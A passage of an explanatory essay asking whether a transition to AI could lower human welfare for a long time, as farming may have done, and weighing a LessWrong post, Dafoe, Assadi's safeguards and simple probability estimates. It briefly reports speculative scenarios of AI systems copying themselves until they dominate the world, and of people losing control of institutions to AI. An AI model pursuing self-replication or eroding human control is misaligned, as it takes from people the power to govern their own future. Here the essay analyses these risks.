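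The ethics would differ too. The total and average views can disagree about farming because it led to many more lives. If AI lowered people's welfare without adding to their number, both views would count the change as bad. Digital minds could revive the disagreement. Assadi imagines AI systems that copy themselves, become the world's main inhabitants and evolve to be better at their jobs. In an extreme case he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they might stop being conscious because consciousness gave them no economic advantage, leaving a huge population with no welfare.

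### The argument that farming eventually paid

An optimist can accept that early farmers suffered and still point out that farming led to modern medicine and wealth. According to the LessWrong post, farming did have long-term benefits, but its bad phase lasted about 10,000 years, compared with about 100 for industry. Ten thousand years is 400 generations of 25 years each, and almost none of those people lived to see the benefits.

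The post overstates the case when it describes the whole period as one of "greatly worsened health and lifespans", because the evidence on both health and survival is more mixed. Dafoe says more cautiously that health and welfare "probably" fell for the median person between the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

AI is spreading over years, so its bad phase could be much shorter than farming's. The post gives odds of 2 to 1 that, if superhuman AI has led to a fairly good future by 2040, people will widely agree that it was clearly harmful for a time. A short transition would let many of the people it harmed share in the later benefits, which early farmers could not do. But it would also leave less time to change laws, retrain workers or correct mistakes.

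People today can foresee some of the harm, and their governments can act on it. Assadi names three things that could stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong agreements between countries, or defences good enough for a society to ignore its rivals. None of these could have stopped farming, because Stone Age people could not coordinate worldwide. AGI might also help by keeping a society's goals stable for a very long time, though they would be the goals of whichever group set them.

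Suppose each of Assadi's three safeguards has a 30% chance of appearing if the earlier ones do not. The chance that none appears is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. To reduce that to 1%, each safeguard would need a nearly 80% chance of appearing if the earlier ones do not. The chance that no safeguard appears equals the chance of an unchosen future only if competition always wins without them, and Assadi leaves open whether such a future would be bad.

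### How much one case can show

If farming did lower welfare as it spread, that shows a technology can do this, but not how often it happens. Suppose someone has no idea what share of major technologies harm most of their users, and so treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After learning of one harmful case, they could still plausibly put the share anywhere from 22% to 97%. Even that range assumes they picked the case at random, whereas writers on AI often choose farming because they think it did harm.

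The LessWrong post says that its sample is tiny and that AI may not belong in the same category as farming and industry. A closer comparison might be the emergence of a new intelligent species, which has even fewer precedents. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on whether AI can replace people in most of the work that institutions need, and on whether people can keep control of those institutions when it does, so it doesn't need a precedent.
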